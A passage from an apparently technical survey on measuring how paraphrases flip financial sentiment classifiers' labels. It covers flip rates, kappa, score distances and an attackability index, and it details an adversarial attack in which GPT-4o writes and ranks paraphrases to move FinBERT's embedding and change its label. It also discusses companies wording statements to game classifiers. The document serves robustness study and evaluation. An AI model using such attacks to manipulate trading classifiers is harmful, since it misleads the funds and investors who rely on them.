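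MAE = (27 × 1 + 5 × 2) / 100 = 0.37.

Every flip adds at least one step and a reversal adds a second, so the MAE minus the flip rate is the share of labels that are reversed, here 0.37 − 0.32 = 0.05, or 5%. Without the flip rate, the MAE is ambiguous. *An Adversarial Attack Approach on Financial LLMs Driven by Embedding-Similarity Optimization* (Can Türetken, 2024) reports MAEs of up to 0.67 for FinBERT and 0.48 for FinGPT. On this coding, 0.67 could mean that 67% of the labels are off by one step, or that half as many are off by two.

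The MAE also depends on which labels the tester compares the predictions with. If the tester uses the correct labels rather than the classifier's own earlier ones, the MAE in the example is 0.11 before the rewriting and 0.40 after it.

### Weighting flips by cost

A simple trading system buys one unit of a stock when the label is positive, sells one unit short when it is negative, and does nothing when it is neutral. A flip from positive to neutral then removes a trade, while a flip from positive to negative reverses it and leaves the fund two units below its intended position.

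To account for this, the tester assigns a penalty to each cell of the transition table and averages the penalties over all sentences. If the penalty is 2 for a reversal and 1 for any other flip, the average is the MAE. If the penalty for a reversal is 5 instead, the average in the example is (27 × 1 + 5 × 5) / 100 = 0.52.

The choice of penalties can change which classifier looks better. A second classifier that flipped on 36 sentences but never reversed a label would have a worse flip rate than the first, 36% against 32%. Its weighted penalty would be 0.36 for any value of *r*, the penalty for a reversal, while the first classifier's is (27 + 5*r*)/100. The two are equal at *r* = 1.8, and above that the second classifier has the lower penalty.

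A fund may also want to assign different costs to flips that remove a trade and flips that create one. Fifteen flips in the example end in neutral, so the fund forgoes a trade and any profit it would have made. Twelve start from neutral, so the fund makes a trade that the original text did not justify, paying fees and risking a loss. The fund should set these costs before the test so that it cannot choose them to suit a classifier it already prefers. Even then, the weighted rate is only a rough guide to money lost, because it treats every headline as equally important and ignores how the trades combine in a portfolio.

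### Consistency without correctness

A program that always answers "neutral" never flips its answer, and in the example its accuracy under attack is 60%, close to the real classifier's 66%.

A program that always answers "neutral" gets a low macro F1. This measure is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each label, so the rare negative label counts as much as the common neutral one. *Reasoning or Overthinking* (2025) uses it as the main measure on PhraseBank for this reason. The always-neutral program has an F1 of 0.75 on neutral and zero on the other two labels, for an average of 0.25. The real classifier's macro F1 falls from 0.89 to 0.59, a large loss but still far better than the always-neutral program.

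Real models can also give consistent answers without relying on their input. Sadanandan and Behzadan replaced the X-rays with blank images and asked the same questions. MedGemma-27B, which had the lowest flip rate of the three models in that comparison at 9.4%, gave the same answer without the image 85% of the time. MedGemma-4B flipped on 18.2% of questions but kept its answer without the image only 66% of the time. Part of the larger model's stability may therefore come from guessing the usual answers to such questions. In sentiment analysis, directional tests serve the same purpose as the blank images, so the share that a classifier passes should be reported alongside its flip rate.

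### Average case, worst case and the number of attempts

When each sentence has several rewordings, there are two ways to calculate a flip rate. The pair-level rate is the share of all rewordings that the classifier labels differently from the original sentence. The any-flip rate is the share of original sentences with at least one such rewording. For a sentence with four rewordings, one of which flips, the pair-level rate is 25% and the any-flip rate is 100%.

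The any-flip rate grows with the number of attempts. If each rewording flips the label with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

For *p* = 5% and *k* = 25, the any-flip rate is 1 − 0.95^25 = 72%. With 4 attempts it is 19%, and with 100 it is 99%. These rates all describe the same classifier, so an any-flip rate is close to meaningless without the number of attempts. The 32% in the running example came from one rewording per sentence. If a tester had tried 25 rewordings per sentence and found flips on 32% of the sentences, the formula would give a flip rate of about 1.5% per rewording.

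Real flips are not independent, so the any-flip rate usually grows more slowly than this. For MedGemma-4B, Sadanandan and Behzadan found a pair-level rate of 4.8%, and any-flip rates of 12.4%, 15.1% and 18.2% for questions with three, four and five paraphrases. If flips were independent, the last three rates would be 13.7%, 17.9% and 21.8%. The gap is wider for FinBERT on PhraseBank. In Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's experiment, four randomly chosen paraphrases flipped about 11% of the sentences. If all sentences were equally fragile, 25 paraphrases would flip about 52%. The measured figure was 31%, and using every available paraphrase raised it only to 39%, because some sentences flip easily while others stay stable across many paraphrases.

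The pair-level rate describes the average case, provided the rewordings resemble what journalists write. The any-flip rate approximates the worst case, which a deliberate attacker looks for. Faghih and colleagues make the same distinction for accuracy. They report the average share of wordings answered correctly and, as a stricter measure, the share of questions answered correctly in every wording.

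One sound paraphrase that changes the label shows that a sentence is vulnerable, but 25 failed attempts do not show that it is safe, because the 26th might succeed. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari therefore treat a failed search as weak evidence of robustness. They recommend reporting the search procedure with the result, including at least the number of attempts, the similarity budget, and whether the search used the classifier's scores to choose its next attempt. Two attacks with the same number of attempts are not necessarily comparable, since a search guided by scores can find in ten attempts what random rewording would miss in a hundred. TextAttack's developers also advise against comparing attacks that have different limits on allowed changes.

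### Agreement beyond chance

Two sets of labels will partly agree even if they have nothing to do with each other, especially when most labels are neutral. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*A*ₒ − *A*ₑ) / (1 − *A*ₑ),

where *A*ₒ is the observed agreement and *A*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. In the running example *A*ₒ is 68%. To find *A*ₑ, multiply each label's share before the rewriting by its share afterwards and add the results:

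*A*ₑ = 0.11 × 0.11 + 0.59 × 0.62 + 0.30 × 0.27 = 0.459.

Kappa is then (0.68 − 0.459) / (1 − 0.459) = 0.41. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. This version treats all flips alike, whereas linearly weighted kappa counts a reversal double. The weighted version is 1 minus the ratio of the observed MAE to the MAE expected by chance, or 1 − 0.37/0.60 = 0.39.

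Kappa can be low despite high agreement when one label dominates. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) compares the stage at which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models failed in 7,763 cases of commercial recommendation. The stages matched 95.1% of the time, but more than 96% of each company's failures were at the first stage, so chance agreement was 93.0% and kappa was only 0.29. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators rating the form of legal summaries agreed exactly on 78.6% of them and never differed by more than a point, yet the weighted kappa was −0.11. Kappa could likewise be low for a classifier that rarely flips if almost all the news it labels is neutral. For the always-neutral program, kappa is undefined because the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

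Several alternatives avoid the collapse by making a different assumption about chance agreement. *RupeeBias* (2026), an audit of economic guidance from language models in India, uses the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, (*kA*ₒ − 1)/(*k* − 1) for *k* labels. With three labels this gives 0.52 in the running example, but it equals 1 − 1.5 × the flip rate, so it adds no information to the flip rate. Gwet's AC1, also commonly used, gives 0.56. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out that chance agreement is calculated from an assumed model of how labels would otherwise fall, not observed, and that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the quantity under study. The values 0.41, 0.52 and 0.56 therefore measure different quantities, and a conventional label such as "moderate agreement" depends on which one the tester chose. For an invariance test, the plain flip rate is easier to interpret.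 Kappa is more useful for comparing datasets with different shares of neutral text, as long as it is reported with the transition table.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two sets of labels, such as those from five instructions. For each text, it takes the share of pairs of labels that agree. If four instructions give "positive" and one gives "neutral", six of the ten pairs agree, or 60%. *A*ₒ is the average of this share over all texts, and *A*ₑ is the sum of the squares of each label's overall share. *Large Language Models as Financial Data Annotators* (Aguda, Siddagangappa and colleagues, 2024) uses Cohen's kappa for pairs of runs and Fleiss' kappa for groups of instructions, on the task of identifying relations between companies, people and dates in financial filings. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Mishra, 2025) calls the average share of agreeing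 pairs, without the correction for chance, the "consistency rate".

Pairwise measures treat all versions equally, whereas a flip rate depends on which version the tester calls the original. If four versions are classified as positive and one as neutral, the pair-level flip rate is 25% when the neutral one is a rewording, but 100% when it is the original. Sadanandan and Behzadan compared the two kinds of rate on 500 questions and found that they correlated at 0.94 and ranked the models in the same order.

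### Probabilities and scores

A classifier's confidence can change a lot without a flip. If the classifier returns a probability for each label, the Jensen-Shannon distance measures how far the whole set of probabilities has moved. Write *p* for the three probabilities before the edit, *q* for those after it and *m* for their average, (*p* + *q*)/2. The distance is

√( ½ Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* log₂(*q*/*m*) ),

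with each sum running over the three labels. It is 0 if nothing has changed and 1 if the two sets have no label in common. The upper limit of 1 requires logarithms to base 2. With natural logarithms the maximum is 0.83, so a tester should state the base.

The distance does not track flips closely. Suppose an edit changes a sentence's probabilities for positive, neutral and negative from 58%, 39% and 3% to 45%, 51% and 4%. The label flips to neutral, but the distance is only 0.11. Another sentence goes from 98%, 1% and 1% to 60%, 35% and 5%. Its label stays positive, but the distance is 0.44. Positive now has a much smaller lead, so it is useful to know that another small edit might flip the label, but this is not yet a failure. For this reason, *Towards a more efficient bias detection in financial language models* uses the distance to decide which sentences to test first and counts a failure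 only when the label changes.

Models that write their answers as text need an extra step to produce the three probabilities. For FinGPT and a similar model, FinMA, the same paper adds up the probabilities of each label's spellings, such as "negative" and "Negative", then rescales the three totals to sum to one. This rescaling discards information about how likely the model was to write something other than a label. If a commercial model returns only the label, the tester cannot calculate the distance.

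Some classifiers return a single score instead, and funds often use it to rank stocks. Spearman's rank correlation compares the ranking before and after the rewriting. If *d* is the change in a text's rank and no two texts tie,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

With only three labels, almost every text ties with another, so this short formula does not apply to labels. ρ depends only on order, so it does not detect a shift that affects all texts equally. If scores of 0.9, 0.2 and −0.5 all fall by 0.3, the correlation between the old and new scores is still 1, although the middle score has changed from positive to negative. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's predictor of how far a paraphrase must be from the original to flip the label has a related weakness. Its predictions correlate at 0.58 with the true distances but consistently underestimate them.

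A high correlation can also hide changes at the top of the ranking, where a fund buys. Suppose a fund scores 100 stocks and buys the five highest. After a rewording, the stocks ranked 1 to 5 swap places with those ranked 6 to 10, and the other 90 stay where they were. Ten stocks have each moved five places, so Σ*d*² is 250 and ρ is still above 0.998, but the fund now buys none of the same stocks.

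## Paraphrases written to change the label

Someone who wants a particular label from a classifier can have a language model write many versions of a sentence and keep one that gets that label. *Sentiment spin* (Leippold, 2023) tested this approach against word-list classifiers, using GPT-3 to reword sentences from Financial PhraseBank. The 2023 working-paper version reports a success rate close to 99% for negative sentences.

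Paraphrasing easily changes the label a word list produces because only the listed words affect the score. "Weak demand led to an operating loss" contains two words that the Loughran-McDonald list counts as negative. Rewriting it as "Customers ordered less, and the quarter ended in the red" leaves none, though the news is just as bad.

Models that read words in context, such as BERT, remained robust in Leippold's experiment. *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023) adds that FinBERT classified financial text better than word lists or GPT-3 given a few examples.

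FinBERT resisted GPT-3's rewordings in 2023, but *Battle of Transformers* (Leippold and Can Türetken, 2024; published in the *Journal of Banking & Finance* in 2026) used the newer GPT-4o to change a large share of FinBERT's and FinGPT's labels. The new attack chooses each paraphrase by its effect on the model under attack, so the 2023 result was a poor predictor of how FinBERT would perform.

### Choosing among 25 paraphrases

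tommijohnsen, reviewing the published article, describes a procedure with four steps:

1. GPT-4o writes 25 paraphrases of a sentence, with instructions to keep its meaning and facts.
2. A program measures how similar each paraphrase is to the original under the reference model, for which the attack again uses GPT-4o, and how similar it is under the target model.
3. The program divides the first similarity by the second and sorts the paraphrases by the result.
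4. GPT-4o checks whether the leading candidates keep the original sentiment. It checks three at most, because checking more brought negligible gains.

The ratio is high when the reference model places a paraphrase close to the original and the target model places it far away. Here are three candidates with invented similarities:

| Paraphrase | Similarity under the reference model | Similarity under the target model | Ratio |
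|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 0.88 | 1.10 |
| B | 0.94 | 0.55 | 1.71 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.42 | 1.90 |

The attack is meant to find paraphrases like B, but C ranks first even though the reference model gives it the lowest similarity score of the three. The ratio allows this because it sets no minimum similarity. A similarity budget of η = 0.5, which requires a cosine of at least 0.875, would have excluded C. In this attack, only the sentiment check in step 4 can keep C out of the results.

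The ratio also does not use labels. A paraphrase can move the target's embedding far without bringing it closer to the boundary with another label, so some high-ranking paraphrases do not change the label. However, the attacker does not need to know the correct label of any sentence, an advantage that Can Türetken points out in the master's thesis that preceded the paper.

Ranking the candidates seems to help. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari flipped about 11% of FinBERT's labels with four paraphrases drawn at random from the same generator, and needed 25 to reach 31%. The ranked attack flips 30% on PhraseBank while checking at most three candidates. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different reference models and selected their sentences differently.

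### How much access the attack needs

Leippold and Can Türetken call their attack white-box, but tommijohnsen says it is "pure black-box" because it uses no gradients (calculations of how each part of the input affects the output).

The attack is better described as white-box, because the attacker needs the target's embedding of every paraphrase to calculate the ratio. For FinBERT, that embedding is the 768 numbers just before the final layer, which a service that returns only a label, with or without probabilities, does not supply. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, who put the attack into mathematical form, likewise define the attacker's aim as moving the target's internal representation as far as possible. But the attack makes only limited use of white-box access. The attacker runs the model normally and reads an intermediate result, which anyone who has downloaded FinBERT can do on a laptop.

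An attacker could submit all 25 paraphrases to a model that returns only labels and keep any that change the label. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's 31% is a fair estimate of how often this would work against FinBERT. An attacker targeting a fund's private system would have to rank the paraphrases with a substitute such as FinBERT, and the published flip rates do not measure how often the chosen paraphrases would also change the private model's label.

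### Results on three datasets

The figures below come from tommijohnsen's review of the published article.

| | FinBERT | FinGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on PhraseBank before the attack | 97.2% | 99.2% |
| Accuracy on PhraseBank after the attack | 71.0% | 78.5% |
| Flip rate, PhraseBank | 30% | 22% |
| Flip rate, Twitter Financial News Sentiment | 54% | low forties |
| Flip rate, SEntFiN | 50% | low forties |

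The starting accuracy matches the 97.2% that Bisharat and Hean (2026), in *Evaluating Financial Sentiment in the Age of AI*, measured for FinBERT on the 2,264 PhraseBank sentences whose annotators all agreed. Araci reported 86% on the whole collection, so the attack probably ran on the unanimous sentences. If so, doubt about the original label explains few of the flips.

Almost all of FinBERT's flips on PhraseBank were new errors. It mislabelled about three of every 100 sentences before they were paraphrased, so at most three of the 30 flips can have started from a wrong label. The other 27 or more changed a correct label to a wrong one, which makes the attack success rate about 28%. The same calculation gives about 21% for FinGPT.

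Results differ on the other datasets. Klement, in the investment newsletter klementoninvesting, averages FinGPT's results over all three datasets and finds that the label flips in about 40% of cases and accuracy falls by about 20%. Both figures can be true only if at least a quarter of the flips started from a wrong label. The flip rates in the forties and fifties therefore show how unstable the labels are, but overstate how many correct labels the attack makes wrong.

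Part of FinBERT's fall on PhraseBank may have little to do with paraphrasing, because the model was trained on most of the original sentences but not on the paraphrases. FinBERT-Tone, a similar model that was not trained on PhraseBank, scored 91.7% on the unanimous sentences in Bisharat and Hean's comparison. If training on the originals explains the gap of five or six points between the two models, about 20 of the 26 points that FinBERT lost still need another explanation.

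FinBERT's flip rate was higher on tweets and Indian headlines, which it had not seen in training. This is consistent with the idea that labels are harder to flip on familiar sentences. But the higher rate could also be because a paraphrase changes a larger part of a short headline, and because the tweets may include borderline cases that testers cannot exclude.

### Which labels changed

According to tommijohnsen, FinBERT changed labels from positive to neutral about as often as from neutral to positive, and changes from positive to negative were over 20% on PhraseBank. That figure could be a share of the positive labels or of the flips. About a quarter of the unanimous sentences are positive and 30% of all labels flipped, so on either reading at least 5% of sentences changed from positive to negative. Annotators almost never disagree about whether a sentence is positive or negative, which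 makes these flips the most convincing failures in the study.

FinGPT drifted towards neutral. Of its positive labels, 35% became neutral on the Twitter dataset and 36% on SEntFiN, while fewer than 11% became negative on any of the three datasets. For a fund that trades on single headlines, tommijohnsen prefers this pattern because missing a trade costs less than making the opposite one. The drift is more of a concern for a fund that averages many headlines, because it shifts the average, whereas flips that run equally in both directions largely cancel. If 40 of a day's 100 headlines are positive and 14 of them turn neutral, average sentiment falls by 0.14 although the news has not changed.

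tommijohnsen's explanation for the drift is that FinGPT's broader training taught it to fall back on "neutral" when the usual cues are missing. But a drift from positive to neutral is also what a perfect classifier would show if some of the paraphrases had lost the information that made the sentence good news. Choosing between these explanations takes a check of the paraphrases themselves.

### Comparisons without direction words

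The published article identifies three kinds of sentence on which the attack succeeds. In one, the reader has to compare two figures without a word such as "rose" or "up" to show the direction. A paraphrase might put the earlier figure first and replace "rose to" with "reached": "From EUR 515 million a year earlier, operating profit reached EUR 566 million." A reader can still tell that profit rose, but the classifiers often fail to compare the figures and label the sentence neutral.

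Araci had already found this weakness in FinBERT on unparaphrased sentences, so the paraphrase does not create it. When the verb is present, a classifier can get the right answer without using the figures. Removing the verb shows that the classifier had not used them.

Separate work on stock returns supports the same conclusion. *The Information Content of News Embeddings* (He, 2026) turned Dow Jones headlines into embeddings with two general-purpose models, RoBERTa-large and a 13-billion-parameter Llama-2, and fitted a regression to forecast the next day's return from the embedding. In controlled rewrites of earnings headlines, the forecasts responded much more strongly to the direction of the news than to the reported figures. Because the study chose its changes in advance, this is cleaner evidence than a collection of successful attacks, though it concerns return forecasts, not sentiment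 labels.

He also found that the embeddings held some information about earnings surprises, the gap between reported and expected earnings, which the fitted forecasts hardly used. If a classifier ignores figures, its embeddings may lack the relevant information, or its final layer may discard it. A developer would need to know which before trying to fix the problem.

The example that opens tommijohnsen's review does not fit this pattern well. The original reads "Operating profit rose 10 percent to EUR 566 million from EUR 515 million", and the paraphrase reads "Operating profit increased to EUR 566 million, up from EUR 515 million". One of the models labelled the original positive and the paraphrase neutral. The paraphrase has two direction words, "increased" and "up", where the original has one, but it omits "10 percent". Perhaps the model had learned to associate percentages with good news,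 or perhaps the new word order was enough to change the label. A tester could find out by making one change at a time.

### Falling losses

FinBERT classifies some reports of shrinking losses correctly but misclassifies others with the same meaning. It labels the statement that a company "narrowed its net loss" positive, but labels it negative when a paraphrase uses "fall" or "drop" instead.

The correct label depends on the noun and the verb together:

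| | rose | fell |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | Positive | Negative |
| Loss | Negative | Positive |

A classifier that looks only at the verb gets the upper row right and the lower row wrong. Its overall accuracy can still be high if most of the test sentences are about profits and sales. It may also classify "narrowed" correctly when the sentence is about losses, because journalists seldom use the word for profits, so a model can learn that it signals good news without learning anything about losses. A test set should include all four combinations, each with several verbs, and the tester should report accuracy on the lower row separately.

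This is the most damaging of the three patterns to FinBERT. The paraphrase keeps all the information in the original, no competent reader would hesitate over it, and FinBERT's new label is the opposite of the correct one.

### Single trigger words

A sentence that forecasts sales of between EUR 950 million and EUR 1 billion is neutral, because a reader without last year's figure can't tell whether that is good or bad. If the paraphrase says that sales should "fall between" the two amounts, FinBERT labels it negative. It treats "fall" as a drop in sales, although here the word only gives a range.

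The error is real, but the example is less clear-cut than the one about losses. "Fall between" is one word away from "fall to between", which would mean a decline, so a hurried human reader might also misread it, and a careful company would avoid it. A better test would use sentences where "fall" cannot mean a decline, such as "The company will publish its strategy in the fall". If FinBERT labels that sentence negative, the word "fall" is clearly the cause.

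These three patterns come from reading only attacks that worked, so they show that such errors happen but not how often. To measure how often FinBERT mislabels falling losses, a tester would need a sample of sentences about falling losses that includes the ones it labels correctly. Even with paraphrases chosen to move its embedding, FinBERT kept its label on 70% of the PhraseBank sentences. That result does not support tommijohnsen's claim that the failures are the dominant behaviour of these classifiers whenever the text differs from their training data.

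### Whether the paraphrases kept their meaning

GPT-4o writes the paraphrases and also checks whether they keep the sentiment. If it gets a sentence's meaning wrong when rewording it, it may well make the same mistake when checking. The ranking makes this problem worse. A paraphrase that changes the meaning is likely to move the target's embedding further than one that preserves it, so faulty paraphrases tend to rank near the top.

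Suppose the highest-ranked paraphrase is faulty for 20 sentences out of 100 and GPT-4o catches 14 of them. If FinBERT correctly changes its label on the other six, a fifth of its 30 flips are wrongly counted as failures, even though the check caught 70% of the faulty paraphrases.

Studies of other tasks suggest that the real share could be larger. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, many of them based on the rule that a paraphrase should leave the answer unchanged. It examined 937 apparent failures by hand and found that about 62% were genuine. The rest included edits that had changed the meaning and answers that differed but were both acceptable. If the same share held for FinBERT on PhraseBank, the 30% flip rate would shrink to about 19%. There is no evidence that it does, since those tests covered many tasks and kinds of edit, and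 three fixed labels leave less room for two acceptable answers.

Lost information is easy to miss in financial sentences. tommijohnsen's opening pair passes a human check because a reader can work out the missing 10 percent from the two remaining figures. A program that requires a paraphrase to keep every figure would reject it. If the paraphrase had also dropped the EUR 515 million, the reader could not work out the size of the increase. The instruction to preserve facts does not determine which of these omissions GPT-4o will treat as leaving the meaning unchanged.

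A sentiment classifier makes a poor replacement for GPT-4o as the judge. *An Exploratory Evaluation of LLM-Assisted Rewriting of Moderate-Complexity Financial Sentences* (2026) describes a pipeline that screens rewritten sentences with FinBERT and with MeaningBERT, a model that scores how well a rewrite keeps the original meaning. The researchers acknowledge that both are proxies that do not fully test whether negation or company names have survived. In an attack on FinBERT, such a screen would also reject every paraphrase that changes FinBERT's label, which are the paraphrases under study.

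Blind human labelling of a random sample of the paraphrases that caused flips would largely settle how many of the flips are genuine. If annotators confirmed the original label for 80 out of 100, the genuine flip rate on PhraseBank would be about 24%, with a sampling error of two or three points. Annotators would probably confirm the original label most often for flips from positive to negative and least often for flips from positive to neutral.

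### Newer prompted models

FinBERT dates from 2019 and FinGPT from 2023. Many funds still run such models because they are cheap, but the results cannot be generalized to the prompted models of 2025 and 2026. No published study appears to have measured how often these newer models change their sentiment label when someone paraphrases a financial text.

The available figures are for accuracy on the original wording. On the unanimous PhraseBank sentences, Bisharat and Hean measured 93.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 92.1% for Qwen 2.5, a small open model with three billion parameters. The difference is not statistically significant. FinBERT scored higher, at 97.2%, but it was trained on the dataset. Comparing Claude's 93.6% with FinBERT's 71.0% after the attack doesn't show that Claude is more robust, because the two models were tested on different sentences and GPT-4o had chosen FinBERT's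 specifically for that model.

The nearest evidence on paraphrases comes from factual questions. In *Hallucination-R1* (2026), researchers trained a model to reword questions without changing their meaning and tested it on questions that OpenAI's GPT-5 had first answered correctly. The table gives the lowest and highest error rates from two sets of results.

| Dataset | Wrong after one paraphrase | Wrong after at least one of five |
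|---|---|---|
| SimpleQuestions | 9.8–9.9% | 25.3–26.0% |
| PopQA | 7.3–8.3% | 13.3–17.6% |
| TruthfulQA | 4.5–6.2% | 11.9–14.6% |

Larger models generally made fewer errors on a single paraphrase, but they still made some. Judging the tone of a sentence that contains all the necessary information may be much easier for a current model than recalling an obscure fact, so GPT-5's figures are a reason to run the test on sentiment but do not predict its result. *FinForesight* found that GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often changed their answers after a rewording. It is closer in subject, but it concerns forecasts rather than sentiment.

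In *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models*, Liu, Li and colleagues attack systems built on Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model, but they add new text to the input instead of rewording it, so we can infer little about paraphrases from their success rates.

A tester could run the missing experiment with little effort by giving a current prompted model the paraphrases that changed FinBERT's label, along with a random sample of those that didn't, and comparing how often the model's label changes in each group. To measure the worst case fairly, the tester would also have to search for paraphrases that change the prompted model's labels. The ratio can't guide that search because commercial providers do not release their models' embeddings, so the tester would have to rely on labels alone.

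### Tampering, journalism and drafting

Writing on klementoninvesting, Klement doubts that anyone could use the attack against a real fund. Hedge funds feed their models with live Twitter data or news from official sources, he argues, so an attacker would first have to break into the feed. This is a good objection if the attacker is an outsider rewriting other people's headlines, but it does not apply to people who write the text in the first place.

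Klement also raises the case of journalists, who reword news without intending to change the label. Reporters at Bloomberg and the *Financial Times* describe the same results in different words, and if a classifier is sensitive to the wording, a fund's position can depend on whose story arrives first. Klement adds that language models now write the summaries at the top of Bloomberg articles, apparently without anyone checking them, so classifiers increasingly classify text written by other models.

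The 30% flip rate greatly overstates how often ordinary rewording changes the label, because journalists don't choose words to maximise the movement of FinBERT's embedding. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's random draws give a better estimate. At least one of four random paraphrases changed the label for 11% of sentences, so a single one must change it for between about 3% and 11%. However, GPT-4o wrote those paraphrases. To measure the effect of real journalism, a tester would collect several agencies' reports of the same announcement and count how often the labels differ, excluding pairs in which one report contains facts that the other lacks.

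Companies have the opportunity and a motive to word their statements for a classifier. Leippold notes that they already adapt their language and disclosures to machine readers. A company could have a language model draft 25 accurate versions of a sentence, run them through FinBERT, and publish the one with the best label, without tampering with anyone's data feed. Some of this would be harmless. A company whose loss has shrunk can write "narrowed" instead of "fell", and the classifier will get the right answer. A company whose profit has dropped could leave out the direction words and write that profit was EUR 515 million after EUR 566 million the year before, in the hope of a neutral label. That sentence is also true, and a human reader would soon notice the drop.

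The flip rates do not measure how much a company would gain, because they count label changes in every direction, not just those that improve the company's label. FinGPT's most common change, from positive to neutral, would hurt the company. If a fund averages the labels of 50 sentences in a press release, changing one from negative to neutral raises the score by only 0.02, so the company would have to reword much of the release to raise its score substantially. A headline is a single sentence, so one flip determines its whole score.

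## Predicting which sentences a paraphrase can flip

Trying 25 paraphrases of every sentence shows which labels flip, but it takes a lot of computing and doesn't explain why some sentences are fragile. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari derive an estimate for each sentence of how far a paraphrase must be from the original before the label can change. The estimate depends on the sentence's margin and on how two models respond to the same rewording. A sentence is fragile if some rewording barely moves it in the reference model but moves it far towards the boundary in the target model.

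The idea extends an older result about a single model, which *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) uses to detect attacks. If a classifier's score never changes by more than *L* for each unit of change in the input, an input with margin *m* keeps its label under any change smaller than *m*/*L*. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari replace *L*, a worst case over all inputs, with the target model's sensitivity near one sentence, and measure the size of the change with the reference model. The resulting estimate is sharper but reliable only for small changes.

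### From paraphrases to matrices

Wording changes in discrete steps, but the theory treats small rewordings of a sentence as if they varied smoothly. Let *u* be a list of numbers that describes a rewording, with *u* = 0 for the original. Each column of the Jacobian matrix J_M shows how the target model's embedding moves when one number in *u* increases slightly. J_P is the corresponding matrix for the reference model. For a small *u*, the two embeddings move by approximately J_M*u* and J_P*u*.

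The squared lengths of these movements are

|J_M*u*|² = *u*ᵀ*Au*, with *A* = J_MᵀJ_M, and

|J_P*u*|² = *u*ᵀ*Bu*, with *B* = J_PᵀJ_P.

An attacker who wants to move the target embedding as far as possible within a similarity budget η makes *u*ᵀ*Au* as large as possible while keeping *u*ᵀ*Bu* at or below η². At the best *u*, the gradients of the two expressions point the same way, which gives

*Au* = λ*Bu*.

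A number λ that solves this equation is a generalised eigenvalue of *A* and *B*. If *B* is the identity matrix, λ is an ordinary eigenvalue of *A*. Multiplying both sides by *u*ᵀ gives *u*ᵀ*Au* = λη², so the attacker does best with the largest solution, λ*, which Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari call the attackability index. The target embedding can move at most η√λ*. Changing the coordinates for *u* does not affect λ*, because the change alters *A* and *B* in the same way.

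### Movement towards the boundary

A movement parallel to the boundary does not flip the label, however long it is. Let *w* be the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary. The movement along *w* is *w*ᵀJ_M*u*, which the attacker now maximises under the same budget.

Substituting *v* = *B*^(1/2)*u* turns the budget into |*v*| ≤ η and the movement into the dot product of *v* with *B*^(−1/2)J_Mᵀ*w*. A dot product is largest when the two vectors point the same way, so the maximum is η times the length of the second vector, or η√Σ_w, where

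Σ_w = *w*ᵀJ_M*B*⁻¹J_Mᵀ*w*.

The label can flip if this movement exceeds the margin γ:

η√Σ_w > γ, or η > γ/√Σ_w = Z_w.

Under the linear model, a paraphrase can therefore flip a sentence once the budget exceeds Z_w, the adjusted margin. A sentence with a large margin can still have a small Z_w if rewording easily moves it towards the boundary.

Movement in one direction can't exceed the greatest movement in any direction, so Σ_w is never larger than λ*. Within the linear model, no flip is therefore possible if η√λ* ≤ γ. This rule is cautious, and it can be applied without knowing *w*.

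With three labels, *w* is computed from the difference between the final-layer weights of the correct label and those of the closest competing label. The calculation does not cover a paraphrase that changes the prediction to the third label without crossing the boundary between those two labels.

### A case in two dimensions

Suppose that *u* and both embeddings have two coordinates, with J_M = diag(3, 1) and *B* = *I*. A step of length 1 in either direction moves the reference embedding by 1, but it moves the target embedding by 3 in the first direction and by 1 in the second. The boundary lies in the second direction, so *w* = (0, 1), and the margin is 0.6.

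Here *A* = diag(9, 1), so λ* = 9. Since J_Mᵀ*w* = (0, 1), Σ_w = 1 and Z_w = 0.6/√1 = 0.6. With a budget of η = 0.3, the embedding can move by up to 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, which is more than the margin of 0.6, but that movement is parallel to the boundary. The embedding can move at most 0.3 towards the boundary, so the label cannot flip. The cautious rule based on λ* guarantees this only up to η = 0.6/3 = 0.2, although no flip is possible until η exceeds 0.6.

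The next table keeps J_M and the margin fixed and changes either the direction of the boundary or the reference model.

| Direction of the boundary, *w* | Reference model, J_P | λ* | Σ_w | Z_w | Can flip at η = 0.3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | diag(1, 1) | 9 | 1 | 0.6 | No |
| (1, 0) | diag(1, 1) | 9 | 9 | 0.2 | Yes |
| (0, 1) | diag(1, 0.1) | 100 | 100 | 0.06 | Yes |

The first and last rows differ only in the reference model, which is a tenth as sensitive to the second kind of rewording in the last row. This lowers Z_w from 0.6 to 0.06. A low Z_w can therefore mean either that the classifier is too sensitive to harmless rewording or that the reference model is not sensitive enough to a real change of meaning.

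Reference models underreact to some changes that matter in finance. The reference model in the FinBERT experiment, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, did little better than guessing on each of the 18 number formats that Deng and colleagues tried. Negation causes similar trouble. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared each sentence with its negation and with another sentence that people had rated for similarity to it. Even when people had rated the other sentence as nearly equivalent to the original, the embedding models placed the negation closer in about 23% of cases. Cao tested larger models from the same family as all-MiniLM-L6-v2, but not that model itself.

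If *u* turns "profit rose" into "profit did not rise", a good classifier should change its label. If the reference model's output barely changes when "not" is added, the theory counts this correct response as a weakness. Z_w measures disagreement between the two models, so someone still has to read the sentences to find out which model is wrong.

### Estimating the matrices for FinBERT

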